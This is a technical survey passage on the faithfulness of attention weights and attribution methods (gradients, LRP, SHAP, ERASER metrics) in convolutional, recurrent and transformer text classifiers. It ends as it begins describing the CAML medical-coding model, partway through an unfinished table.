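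In the hierarchical networks, replacing recurrence with convolution made much less difference. These networks attend over sentences, and a Yelp review has seven on average. A filter five sentences wide covers most of the review, so a convolutional encoder spreads information almost as widely as a recurrent one. This supports the view that the difference depends on the share of the text each position can draw on, rather than on convolution itself. A deep convolutional network whose windows cover hundreds of words might therefore behave more like a recurrent one.

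Early flips do not prove that attention weights are faithful, however. Without an encoder, random removal also flipped decisions sooner in most cases, and Serrano and Smith conclude that these networks had more fragile decisions. The networks without an encoder were also less accurate. On Amazon, the flat networks reached 56.6% accuracy with recurrence, 54.4% with convolution and 50.2% without an encoder. Some of the earlier flips may reflect less confident predictions.

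Comparing rankings within the same network is more informative. Without an encoder, attention was about as good as the gradient or better, although the product of the two was still often the most efficient. With convolution, attention was still worse than the gradient. Limiting the context to five words thus made attention weights more useful for finding what a decision depended on, but still not as useful as scores that account for the final layer.

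### Later comparisons across encoders

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the same three rankings on five encoders, including BERT with an attention layer on top. Their convolutional encoder had 32 filters of each width (1, 3, 5 and 7). They deleted words from the text and reran the whole network, which is a stricter test of a word heatmap. The table gives averages over five datasets and two types of attention. "Product" is attention weight times gradient.

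| Encoder | Decisions flipped by deleting the top word: attention | Same: product | Share of words deleted before a flip: attention | Same: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8% | 5.7% | 59% | 52% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 6.2% | 8.3% | 56% | 44% |
| GRU (recurrent) | 6.2% | 8.3% | 57% | 43% |
| Convolutional | 9.3% | 13.9% | 45% | 27% |
| Word by word | 8.0% | 13.7% | 41% | 17% |

As before, the two encoders with little or no context need fewer deletions, and attention is less efficient than the product in every row. For the convolutional encoder, following the product means deleting 27% of the words on average. Following the attention weights means deleting 45%, and an explanation that includes almost half the text is of little use to a reader.

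The two tests work differently, which makes their agreement stronger evidence. Deleting a word before the encoder removes its signal from every position, so a recurrent network can no longer use copies of that signal at other positions. If attention weights still identify the important words less well in recurrent networks than in convolutional ones, the likely reason is that a high weight at one position may reflect a word somewhere else. After a convolution, that word is at most a few places away. Jain and Wallace found that attention correlated more strongly with gradients for an averaging encoder than for a BiLSTM, which is consistent with this explanation.

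Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned the adversarial training of Wiegreffe and Pinter into a score called AtteFa. After training an adversarial copy of a network, they divide the difference in predictions by the difference in attention weights, each scaled by its maximum, with an upper limit of 1:

$$\mathrm{AtteFa} = \min\left( \frac{\mathrm{TVD}/0.5}{\mathrm{JSD}/0.693},\; 1 \right).$$

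A low score means the copy's attention weights could differ greatly with little change in its predictions. On six real datasets, recurrent networks scored between 0.01 and 0.12, and word-by-word networks between 0.19 and 0.44.

The spreading is easy to see in their artificial texts. In one set, each text had 50 to 100 words, one expressing a sentiment and the rest all "something". The recurrent copy's attention differed from the original's by as much as the measure allows, yet its F1 score was only slightly lower (0.947, down from 0.974). The score was 0.03, against 0.82 for the word-by-word network.

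The size of the scores is harder to interpret. A copy that assigns every text to one class is wrong about half the time on balanced data, and if its weights differ completely from the original's, it scores about 0.5. This happened with word-by-word networks on the artificial texts with five or ten sentiment words. Amini and Kosseim note that changing the weights was easier than preserving the predictions. They did not test a convolutional network, and the score might be unfair to one. If all the attention in its copy moved from the sentiment word to the word beside it, whose window also covers the sentiment word, the weights would count as completely different even though the highlight had moved by only one word.

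*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) doesn't fit the pattern. It uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each text, the researchers ranked the encoder's vectors by attention weight. They then pooled the vectors of each rank across all texts and estimated the mutual information between each pool and the network's output. If vectors with higher attention weights carry more information about the output, the top-ranked pool should have the highest mutual information.

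With additive attention, the rank correlation between weight and information averaged 0.92 for a BiLSTM and 0.88 for a convolutional encoder with filters up to 15 words wide. The average over all three encoders was 0.80, which implies about 0.60 for the word-by-word encoder. The encoders ranked in the reverse order in the erasure tests.

The tasks are part of the explanation, because Wen and colleagues included question answering and inference between sentences, on which the word-by-word encoder did particularly badly. For text classification alone, the additive-attention results were broadly similar across encoders. The measure also differs from erasure in two ways. It is an average over many texts, so it can be high even if the weights are wrong for a particular review. And a vector can be informative about the output without influencing it. In a recurrent network that copies the verdict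 to many positions, all of those vectors predict the output well, whether or not the classifier uses them. Wen and colleagues accept that the vectors still have to be linked back to the words. Their results therefore support attention as a guide to informative vectors, even in convolutional networks, but not as a guide to the words that caused a decision.

They also found that the type of attention mattered more than the choice between BiLSTM and convolution. The correlation for dot-product attention averaged only 0.45. Low correlations tended to occur where the weights were nearly equal, so a heatmap with small differences in colour deserves little trust. Making the weights more unequal raised the correlation or left it unchanged in 59 of 63 classification models.

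### Attention in transformer classifiers

Transformers mix information more thoroughly than the other encoders. Every layer uses attention to combine vectors from the whole text, and the next layer combines the results again. In the table above, BERT is last in every column, as the context-width explanation predicts.

Recent work is mostly cautious about raw attention weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the objection from the swapping experiments and describes attention rollout and relevance propagation as standard methods for transformers. Attention rollout averages each layer's table of attention weights with the identity matrix, which represents the part of each vector that bypasses attention, and multiplies the results across layers. Rollout tracks this mixing across layers, but it uses only the weights, so it cannot show which class a word favours. Relevance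 propagation divides the class score among the inputs, working layer by layer through all parts of the network. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) also holds that attention weights influence the output only indirectly, and combines them with established explanation methods.

Some developers report better results. *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports* (2025) presents a small hierarchical transformer that rates companies' risk from their reports. Removing the words or sentences with the most attention lowered the model's performance in every year from 2018 to 2024, most steeply for the first words removed. The paper calls this strong support for the faithfulness of its explanations. The steep initial drop suggests that the highest weights do pick out useful words. But removing any words takes information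 away, so the decline is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the decline from removing random words. Even then, attention may rank words poorly, as it did in the older networks, where it still beat a random order.

### What erasure can miss

Erasing positions may produce a text or average unlike the network's training data, so the network's response may reveal little about how it handles normal text. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) criticizes tests that delete whole words for this reason, and proposes weakening each word's vector in proportion to its importance score instead. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) found that two common erasure measures hardly distinguished between explanation methods. Their scores had standard deviations across methods of only 0.01 and 0.02, compared with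 0.25 for a test that compares explanations of the same text in different languages. The paper attributes this to noise from unfamiliar inputs, but the measures have different scales, so the raw numbers don't prove that the noise was larger than the differences between methods.

Serrano and Smith's procedure avoids part of the problem because it never feeds the network a broken sentence, and rescaling keeps the averaged vector within the range of the text's own position vectors. This seems adequate for the first few removals. It is less convincing when the decision flips only after 90% of the positions are removed, because the classifier is then working from an average of the remaining vectors that no real text would produce. The late flips in recurrent networks are good evidence that the top positions were not necessary, but the exact point of the flip means little.

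*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that attention weights depend on the rest of the network. The objection applies to erased weights as well as swapped ones. It is serious deep inside a transformer, where many later layers process the altered vectors. It matters less when only a linear layer follows, because the effect of each removal can then be calculated with simple arithmetic.

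Retraining the network after each removal would make the altered inputs familiar to it, but as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out, the test would then describe a new model instead of the one in use. The test also could not distinguish a bad explanation from redundant data. If a review contains both "awful" and "waste", a retrained network can learn to rely on "waste" once "awful" is removed, so "awful" will seem unimportant even if the original network depended on it.

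### Two ways to make attention more faithful

Chrysostomou and Aletras tried to reduce the influence of context by giving every word in the vocabulary a learned score $g$ that is the same wherever the word occurs. The network multiplies each position by the score of its word $x_t$ before averaging:

$$\mathbf{h}_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, g_{x_t}\, \mathbf{h}_t .$$

In the simplest version, $g$ is the sum of the entries in a word's vector, multiplied by one number learned for that word. The second version learns a separate number for each entry, and the third passes the scaled vector through a small convolution that processes each word separately. Classification performance stayed about the same.

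With the simplest version, the share of words that had to be erased before the decision flipped fell from 43% to 16% for the GRU, from 27% to 16% for the convolutional encoder and from 17% to 15% for the word-by-word encoder. The reduction was largest for the encoder that mixed in the most context. On the discharge summaries about anaemia, the average number of words that had to be erased fell from 220 to 44.

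All of these figures are for the product of weight and gradient. Scaling did not improve the plain attention weights of the convolutional networks. Deleting the word with the highest weight flipped 9.3% of decisions without scaling and 5.4% to 6.2% with it, depending on the version. A likely reason is that the weight a position actually receives is now $\alpha_t g_{x_t}$, which may even be negative, so a heatmap of $\alpha_t$ leaves out one more factor than before. The product does not have this problem because the gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ includes $g_{x_t}$. Adding the scaling while still displaying attention weights would probably make the display worse.

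Some of the gain may also arise because scaling makes decisions easier to flip. On the tweets about drug reactions, with a convolutional encoder and additive attention, flipping decisions by leave-one-out ranking required erasing 80% of the words without scaling and 57% with it. That ranking does not use attention. On the anaemia summaries, however, the leave-one-out ranking did worse after scaling, so easier flipping cannot be the whole explanation.

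Tutek and Šnajder worked on the encoder instead. Besides the penalty that ties each encoder vector to its word vector, they tried a second training task, in which the encoder predicts words masked in its input. Both encourage the network to keep information about each word at its own position. They tested the networks by shuffling the attention weights rather than erasing positions. The table shows F1 scores for recurrent networks with additive attention, each followed by the points lost after shuffling.

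| Dataset | Normal training | Tied vectors | Hidden-word task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2, −5.0 | 83.5, −18.0 | 82.8, −15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9, −3.9 | 95.0, −14.6 | 95.2, −6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9, −14.1 | 91.4, −43.2 | 91.5, −66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3, −13.4 | 87.1, −43.3 | 87.5, −26.5 |
| Anaemia | 92.4, −22.4 | 91.3, −27.6 | 89.7, −37.7 |

The decisions became more dependent on where the attention fell, while F1 dropped by at most 2.7 points. As the worked example showed, this dependence is only weak evidence of faithfulness. The change in the vectors is stronger evidence. With tied vectors, the average probability that a single position gives to the correct class fell from 0.887 to 0.615 on AG News and from 0.811 to 0.577 on 20 Newsgroups, so most positions were no longer enough on their own to decide the class.

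Tutek and Šnajder warn that their methods are not foolproof. They did not test convolutional encoders. The filters in such encoders span only a few words, which already limits how far information spreads between positions, so tying would have less to correct.

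## Other ways of scoring words, and the difficulty of checking them

In the erasure tests, rankings that used gradients usually beat attention weights, even on convolutional networks. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why anyone who can compute gradients should use attention as an explanation at all. They observe that most papers in the debate aim to find the input words that mattered most for a prediction, usually for a model's developer, who cares more about faithfulness than plausibility. For that goal and reader, they call it "impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention as explanation". Attribution methods score the words directly and typically cover the whole computation from word vectors to output, whereas an attention weight reflects one step, after the encoder has already mixed information from different words. A gradient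 takes only one forward and one backward pass, so computing time is no reason to prefer attention either.

They limit the claim to that goal and reader. Attention may suit other purposes, and they mention an experiment in which people finished a task faster with supervised attention weights than with random or unsupervised ones.

Bastings and Filippova argue convincingly about what attribution methods are for, but they don't show that the methods succeed, and they endorse none in particular. Covering the whole computation is also less of an advantage in a network with a single convolutional layer, where the attention-weighted class scores can already be divided exactly among the words.

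### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient by itself measures sensitivity, the change in output that would follow a small change in a word's vector. Bastings and Filippova distinguish this from saliency, the effect of the word that is actually there. Multiplying the gradient by the word's own vector turns the first into the second:

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{w}_i} f_c \cdot \mathbf{w}_i .$$

The toy network with max-pooling, which classifies "the film is not good" as negative with probability 0.953, shows the difference. The gradient of that probability has length 0.068 for "not" and 0.034 for "good", so "good" looks half as important as "not". The product of gradient and vector, which is the gradient score computed earlier, is 0.136 for "not" and zero for "good". The two scores differ for "good" because another word in the last slot could have moved the output, but "good" itself does not.

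Even 0.136 understates the role of "not". The network is nearly certain, and near certainty the probability hardly responds to small changes, a problem known as saturation. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative baseline $\mathbf{b}$, such as all-zero vectors, to the real text:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\mathbf{w}_i} f_c\!\left(\mathbf{b} + \tfrac{k}{m}(\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{b})\right) \cdot (\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{b}_i) .$$

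With many steps, "not" scores 0.453 and every other word scores zero. The scores add up to the rise in probability from 0.5 for the baseline to 0.953 for the text. This property is called completeness.

Max-pooling passes the gradient only to each filter's highest-scoring n-gram. If a filter has no constant term, all its scores grow in proportion along the path from zero, so the same n-gram scores highest throughout. With a constant term or another baseline, the highest-scoring n-gram may change along the path, and the method then divides the credit among several n-grams.

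### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the logit of one class and hands it back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total the same. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, adapted it to convolutional text classifiers. At the linear layer, each pooled score $p_j$ receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

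$$R_j = \frac{p_j W_{cj}}{\sum_{j'} p_{j'} W_{cj'}}\, z_c .$$

At the max-pooling step the rule is winner-take-all. The n-gram with the highest score receives all of $R_j$ and every other n-gram receives nothing. The convolution then divides each n-gram's share among its words, again in proportion. (Arras and colleagues also spread the constant terms evenly over the inputs and add a small number that keeps the denominators away from zero.)

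In the toy review, the logit of 2.5 for "negative" is the sum of 3 from filter 1 and −0.5 from filter 2. Both amounts go to the phrase "is not good". Filter 1's 3 splits into 2 for "not" and 1 for "good", and filter 2's −0.5 goes to "good", so the totals are 2 for "not" and 0.5 for "good".

These scores match the exact split by word, which is possible for any network with one convolution, max-pooling and one linear layer. Multiplying the gradient of the logit by each word's vector also gives the same scores. In such a network, LRP therefore differs from these methods only in how it treats the constants.

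### LIME and SHAP

Neither LIME nor SHAP needs access to the inside of the network. LIME, as described earlier, fits a linear formula to the network's outputs for versions of the text with random words replaced. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present, the score of word $i$ in a text of $n$ words is

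$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right] .$$

A word's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the model's output when the words of the text are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. A text of 20 words has about a million subsets, so programs usually sample them. KernelSHAP, a common version of this method, fits a weighted linear formula much as LIME does.

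The methods give different results when a text repeats a point. Suppose a review contains "awful" in one sentence and "dreadful" in another, a single filter scores them 3 and 2.9, and the pooled score is the logit for "negative".

| Method | "awful" | "dreadful" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × vector, integrated gradients, LRP | 3 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.1 | 0 |
| SHAP, or LIME with all four versions weighted equally | 1.55 | 1.45 |

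Every row is correct. Max-pooling took its score from "awful" alone, as the first row shows. Deleting either word would change almost nothing, because the other would replace it. The last row averages over cases with and without the other word. A developer tracing the calculation needs the first row, but the last is more useful for finding out which words would have to be removed to change the classification.

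Arras and colleagues welcome the sparse heatmaps that winner-take-all produces because a reader can take them in at a glance. The heatmaps may be sparse partly because they leave out passages that would have led to the same classification.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni designed two further methods for explaining convolutional text classifiers, Grad-CAM-Text and extracted decision trees, and tested them with people. Researchers in medical coding have combined attention weights with gradients.

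### Three comparisons on convolutional classifiers

Arras and colleagues trained convolutional networks with filters one, two or three words wide to sort posts from 20 Newsgroups into its twenty topics. The best network reached 80.19% accuracy, about the same as a linear classifier on word counts (80.10%). They deleted words in the order of their scores, reclassified the posts, and concluded that LRP finds relevant words better than the squared gradient does.

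They also wanted to compare the two models, but they argue that deletion can't do this because removing the same words may affect two classifiers very differently. Instead, they added up the word vectors of each post, weighted by LRP score, and tested whether posts with similar sums belonged to the same topic. By this measure, the convolutional network was more explainable than the word-count model.

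But models that rely on topical words score better on this measure, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. For space, the network's top words were "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA", while the word-count model's included the names "pat" and "henry". Of the 201 occurrences of "henry" in the training posts, 79.1% were in the space group. The word-count model is linear, so its scores are exact and show that it did use the name, which a developer should want to know.

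Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, object to deleting words because a missing word also breaks up the n-grams around it. Instead, they removed parts of the network's internal representation, either whole filters or single entries of the word vectors across the entire text. Their network had filters three, four and five words wide. They compared LRP with signed gradients on short Yelp reviews and on 961 customer reports from a bank, each labelled as low or high financial risk. The table gives accuracy after they removed the highest-scoring features.

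| Removed | Random | Gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 vector entries, positive reviews | 92.7% | 96.4% | 2.1% |
| 150 vector entries, negative reviews | 92.4% | 98.1% | 95.7% |
| 150 vector entries, low-risk reports | 100% | 95.2% | 6.0% |
| 150 vector entries, high-risk reports | 98.8% | 100% | 89% |
| 7 filters, all reviews | 99.3% | 63% | 59.7% |
| 7 filters, all reports | 98.9% | 94.0% | 89.1% |

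Xiong and colleagues conclude that LRP is better at finding relevant features, but their results differ by class. On negative reviews, removing the entries LRP ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. Perhaps the network defaults to "negative" and "high risk" when little evidence is left, in which case only the other two classes can lose much accuracy.

Much of LRP's large lead on vector entries may also come from comparing it with a raw gradient, which, unlike LRP, doesn't take the size of an entry into account. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Arras and colleagues tried the gradient multiplied by the vector, which would have come close to LRP in a network with one convolutional layer.

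In a third, more informative test, Xiong and colleagues took 415 complaints that the network had correctly assigned to "bank account or service" and removed ten filters from the network. When they chose the filters by LRP score for the correct class, 69 complaints moved to "credit card", compared with 317 when they chose them by the difference between the scores for the two classes. The difference is evidently more useful to show a developer who wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

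Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) made the broadest of the comparisons in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained convolutional, recurrent and BERT classifiers, five of each, on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (the e-SNLI data), classifying the sentiment of movie reviews, and classifying the sentiment of tweets. They judged the explanations on five properties, including agreement with words people had marked as important. To measure faithfulness, they masked increasing shares of the words (0%, 10%, 20% and so on), highest-scoring first, and took the area under the resulting performance curve. A smaller area indicates a more faithful explanation. The table shows some of the results for the convolutional network.

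| Method | e-SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 34.2 | 49.0 | 35.7 |
| Gradient × vector, length | 31.6 | 49.2 | 35.9 |
| Gradient × vector, average | 47.1 | 62.1 | 64.5 |
| Occlusion (one word set to zero) | 54.3 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Shapley sampling | 51.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 |
| LIME | 56.2 | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Random order | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are best for all three architectures. These methods also require little computation. For the convolutional network on tweets, Shapley sampling took about a thousand times as many operations as computing a gradient.

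On movie reviews, which average 835 words, no method in the table clearly beat a random order. However, the paper prints one random baseline for all three architectures, so it is uncertain how a random order would have done on this one. The method in the third row multiplies the gradient and the word vector entry by entry and averages the results, which gives their dot product divided by the number of entries. In a network of this design, the words' dot products add up to the logit, apart from constants, so the method should have done well. Yet it did worse than random on two of the three tasks, while the norm of the same entry-by-entry product, which has no sign and doesn't add up to the logit, was among the best.

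Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging smooths out the differences between words, but dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking. All four methods in the table with signed scores did badly, so the cause may be how the test handles signed scores. Occlusion's poor result is another reason for caution, because occlusion measures what happens when a word is masked, which is almost what the test measures.

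None of the three studies included attention weights, so the evidence that gradients beat attention in convolutional networks still comes from the erasure tests. Those tests usually took the gradient with respect to the attention weight rather than the word.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Much recent work checks explanations with two measures from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues published in 2020. Let $r$ be the words that an explanation picks out and $f_c$ the probability of the predicted class. Then

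$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_c(x) - f_c(r) .$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the chosen words, and sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other words. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score.

Suppose one explanation of the toy review picks "not" and another picks "good", and we replace each removed word with a zero vector. Removing "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.953 to 0.5, while keeping only "not" leaves it at 0.953.

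| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.453 | 0 |
| "good" | 0 | 0.453 |

Here the measures agree that "not" is the right choice. They disagree on the review with "awful" and "dreadful". Picking "awful" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a comprehensiveness of only 0.005, because "dreadful" keeps the prediction almost unchanged when "awful" is removed. The low comprehensiveness comes from the repetition in the review and is little evidence against the explanation, which names the word the network used.

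### Deleted words and odd inputs

Both measures also depend on how one removes a word, and as in the erasure tests, the altered text may be unlike the training data. In a convolutional network, deleting a word can also create an n-gram that was not in the text. For example, if "only" has the vector (0, 0), the toy network gives "the film is not only good" a probability of 0.818 for "negative". Deleting "only" brings "not" and "good" together and raises the probability to 0.953. The signed leave-one-out score of "only" is therefore −0.135, as if the word were evidence for "positive", although its zero vector adds nothing to any filter's output.

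Replacing words with a placeholder keeps the other words in position and avoids this effect. But if the network was not trained on texts made mostly of placeholders, its confidence on such texts means little.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed that a model's confidence can mean little. The researchers repeatedly removed the word scored as least important from an input, recomputing the scores each time, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The words that remained could be ones a reader would consider unimportant. A reading-comprehension model that had correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" gave the same answer when only "did" was left of the question, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, 2.3 words remained for these questions and 1.5 words in a task that asked whether one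 sentence contradicts or follows from another.

When people saw only the remaining words, their score on the reading questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7. When they had to choose between the remaining words and the same number of random words, they chose the remaining words about half the time. Important words were often removed early. In a question about where the Broncos practised, "Broncos" had the lowest importance score, so it was removed first, and the model still answered correctly without it.

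Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. After further training that rewarded uncertainty on such remainders, the average remainder for the reading questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy. But overconfidence may not fully explain the result. When the researchers gave 150 remainders from the sentence task to a second model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the first for 81.3% of them. Such high agreement on seemingly meaningless fragments suggests that some of the leftover words carry a real statistical cue in the data, which would make them implausible but partly faithful.

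Either way, sufficiency becomes hard to trust, because an explanation consisting only of "did" would score perfectly. Feng and colleagues used mostly recurrent models for text. They report similar results for sentiment analysis but none for a convolutional network.

### What complete scores cannot guarantee

Even scores that are right by their own definition may not help with the questions people usually ask, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem applies to scoring methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, whenever one model's output is the sum of two others', its scores are the sum of theirs. The class of possible models must also be moderately rich, as neural networks easily are. Under these conditions, any rule that uses the scores to infer how the model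 would respond to a change in a feature can do no better than guessing in the worst case. The rate at which it correctly answers yes and the rate at which it correctly answers no then add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

The two-word review gives an idea of why. Compare the network that responds to either word with one that needs both:

| Words present | Logit, either word enough | Logit, both needed |
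|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "awful" only | 3 | 0.1 |
| "dreadful" only | 2.9 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

SHAP assigns "awful" a score of 1.55 and "dreadful" a score of 1.45 in both networks. Nobody could tell from these scores whether deleting "awful" would leave the logit at 2.9, as it does in the first network, or reduce it to zero, as it does in the second.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real classifiers behave this badly. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitably changed inputs. This is easy with a convolutional classifier, because each run takes little compute. To find out whether the classification would stay the same without "awful", one can delete the word and run the classifier again.

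### Comparing faithfulness scores between models

Some researchers also use these tests to claim that one model is easier to explain faithfully than another. Atanasova and colleagues found that seven of nine methods had their best faithfulness scores on the convolutional network, and they suggest that its simple architecture is the reason. But the area under a performance curve depends on the model's score before any words are masked. On movie reviews, ranking words by the length of the gradient gave an area of 36.2 for the recurrent network and 49.0 for the convolutional one, where lower is better. The recurrent network also started with a lower F1 score, 0.567 against 0.773. Dividing each area by the starting score gives about 0.64 and 0.63, which nearly removes the difference.

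Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, identify a more general problem. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in the output as one removes words in order of importance. The highest and lowest values that any order could reach differ from model to model. Imagine the two-word review in a network where either word is enough and in one that responds only to "awful". A perfect ranking puts "awful" first in both. In the first network the probability drops by 0.005 and then by 0.453 in total, for an AOPC of 0.229. In the second it drops by 0.453 at once, for an AOPC of 0.453. The second explanation seems twice as faithful, although neither could be improved. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by its limits,

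$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}} ,$$

which gives both rankings a 1. They report that rescaling can radically change the results of comparisons between models.

This also affects the erasure tests of attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras had to delete more words to flip BERT's decisions than the convolutional network's, and some of that gap may reflect how easily each network's decisions change rather than how good its attention weights are. Their comparison of attention with other scores inside the same network doesn't have this problem.

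A study of legal documents shows that such differences are hard to interpret even between near-identical models. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a transformer, to predict which human-rights articles a case concerns. They trained a second version with a penalty meant to weaken social stereotypes, and explained both with SHAP. The penalty did not make the predictions fairer, and the F1 scores were similar (0.670 and 0.656). Yet sufficiency, for which lower scores are better, got worse in all five training runs. With the top 5% of tokens kept, it rose from 0.128 to 0.170. A control that used randomly matched word pairs in the penalty had a similar effect.

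El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that the explanations became less faithful, and that an auditor could not have used explanation quality as a stand-in for fairness. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is less certain because there may be a problem with the measure. Keeping ten times as many tokens should bring the prediction noticeably closer to the original. Yet when the share of tokens kept rose from 1% to 10%, sufficiency barely changed in the original model (from 0.129 to 0.128), and in the second model the prediction moved further away (from 0.160 to 0.180). The score may mostly reflect how each model reacts to heavily masked text. SHAP also had only 128 altered texts for inputs of up to 512 tokens, though integrated gradients changed in the same direction. El Kacemi and colleagues leave it to future tests without masking to decide whether the model's reasoning changed.

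Researchers haven't agreed on a better measure. Saha and colleagues write that evaluation protocols for explanations are not yet mature. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) note that faithfulness measures often contradict one another. They argue that a set of scores that correctly ranks the effect of removing any group of words would be optimal on ten common measures at once. Their proof assumes that such scores exist, but they may not when a text repeats itself. Suppose "awful" and "dreadful" are each enough for the classifier to reach its decision, and "slow" adds a little of its own. Removing "slow" alone matters more than removing "awful" alone, so "slow" needs the higher score. But removing "awful" and "dreadful" together matters more than removing "slow" and "dreadful", so "awful" would also have to score higher than "slow", which is impossible with one score per word.

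Developers mostly don't need a better method for a convolutional classifier with max-pooling and one linear layer, because splitting the score exactly by word already shows which words the calculation used. For deeper networks, they have good reason to prefer gradient-based scores to attention weights, but a better result on an erasure test means only that masking the top-ranked words changed the output more. The test doesn't show whether "not" and "good" acted together or separately, and Bastings and Filippova themselves say that one weight per word counts as an explanation only in a very narrow sense.

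## Medical coding, where attention over convolutions served as the explanation

Hospitals translate each patient's record into standard diagnosis and procedure codes for billing and statistics. Most use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The work is slow and error-prone. A coder may have to read thousands of words and choose among more than 140,000 codes (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024, *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*). Classifiers can suggest codes, but the coder then has to find the passage that justifies each suggestion. Most developers of explainable coding systems have used attention weights to point to that passage, without comparing them with other scores.

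*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) introduced CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), an early and influential example of using attention as an explanation. The network has one convolutional layer and a separate set of attention weights for every code. Sarah Wiegreffe later co-wrote the main reply to Jain and Wallace.

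### How CAML assigns codes

Mullenbach and colleagues trained CAML on 47,724 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care records. The average summary had 1,485 words and about 16 of the 8,922 codes in the label set.

CAML cuts each summary to at most 2,500 words and replaces every word with a vector of 100 numbers. Fifty filters, each ten words wide, then slide over the text. CAML pads the text with zeros at both ends so that each filter produces one number per word. A summary of $N$ words therefore becomes $N$ vectors $\mathbf{h}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{h}_N$ of 50 numbers each, which all codes share.

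Each code $l$ also has two learned vectors of its own. One, $\mathbf{u}_l$, determines the attention weights, and the other, $\boldsymbol{\beta}_l$, turns the weighted average into a logit:

$$\alpha_{l,n} = \frac{e^{\mathbf{u}_l \cdot \mathbf{h}_n}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{\mathbf{u}_l \cdot \mathbf{h}_m}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_l = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_{l,n} \mathbf{h}_n, \qquad \hat{y}_l = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\beta}_l \cdot \mathbf{v}_l + b_l).$$

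The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ gives every code its own probability, since a patient can have many codes at once.

Suppose a note has three positions, with the vectors (2, 0) for a blocked airway, (0, 2) for diabetes and (0, 0) for a remark about transport. If the airway code has $\mathbf{u}$ = (1, 0), its attention weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the diabetes code has $\mathbf{u}$ = (0, 1), its weights are 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, so the same text yields a different heatmap for each code.

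Only a linear layer follows the attention, so the earlier decomposition holds exactly for each ten-word window. Apart from the constant, the logit of code $l$ is the sum of $\alpha_{l,n} s_{l,n}$ over the windows, where $s_{l,n} = \boldsymbol{\beta}_l \cdot \mathbf{h}_n$. As before, $s_{l,n}$ can be negative, so the window with the highest weight may count against the code. The weights also sum to one for every code, so a heatmap will highlight some text even for the roughly 8,900 codes that do not apply to a given patient.

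The table gives micro-F1, which pools all pairs of summaries and codes before computing F1. The last column is for a smaller task with the 50 most common codes and 8,067 training summaries.

| Model | 8,922 codes | 50 codes |
|---|---|---|
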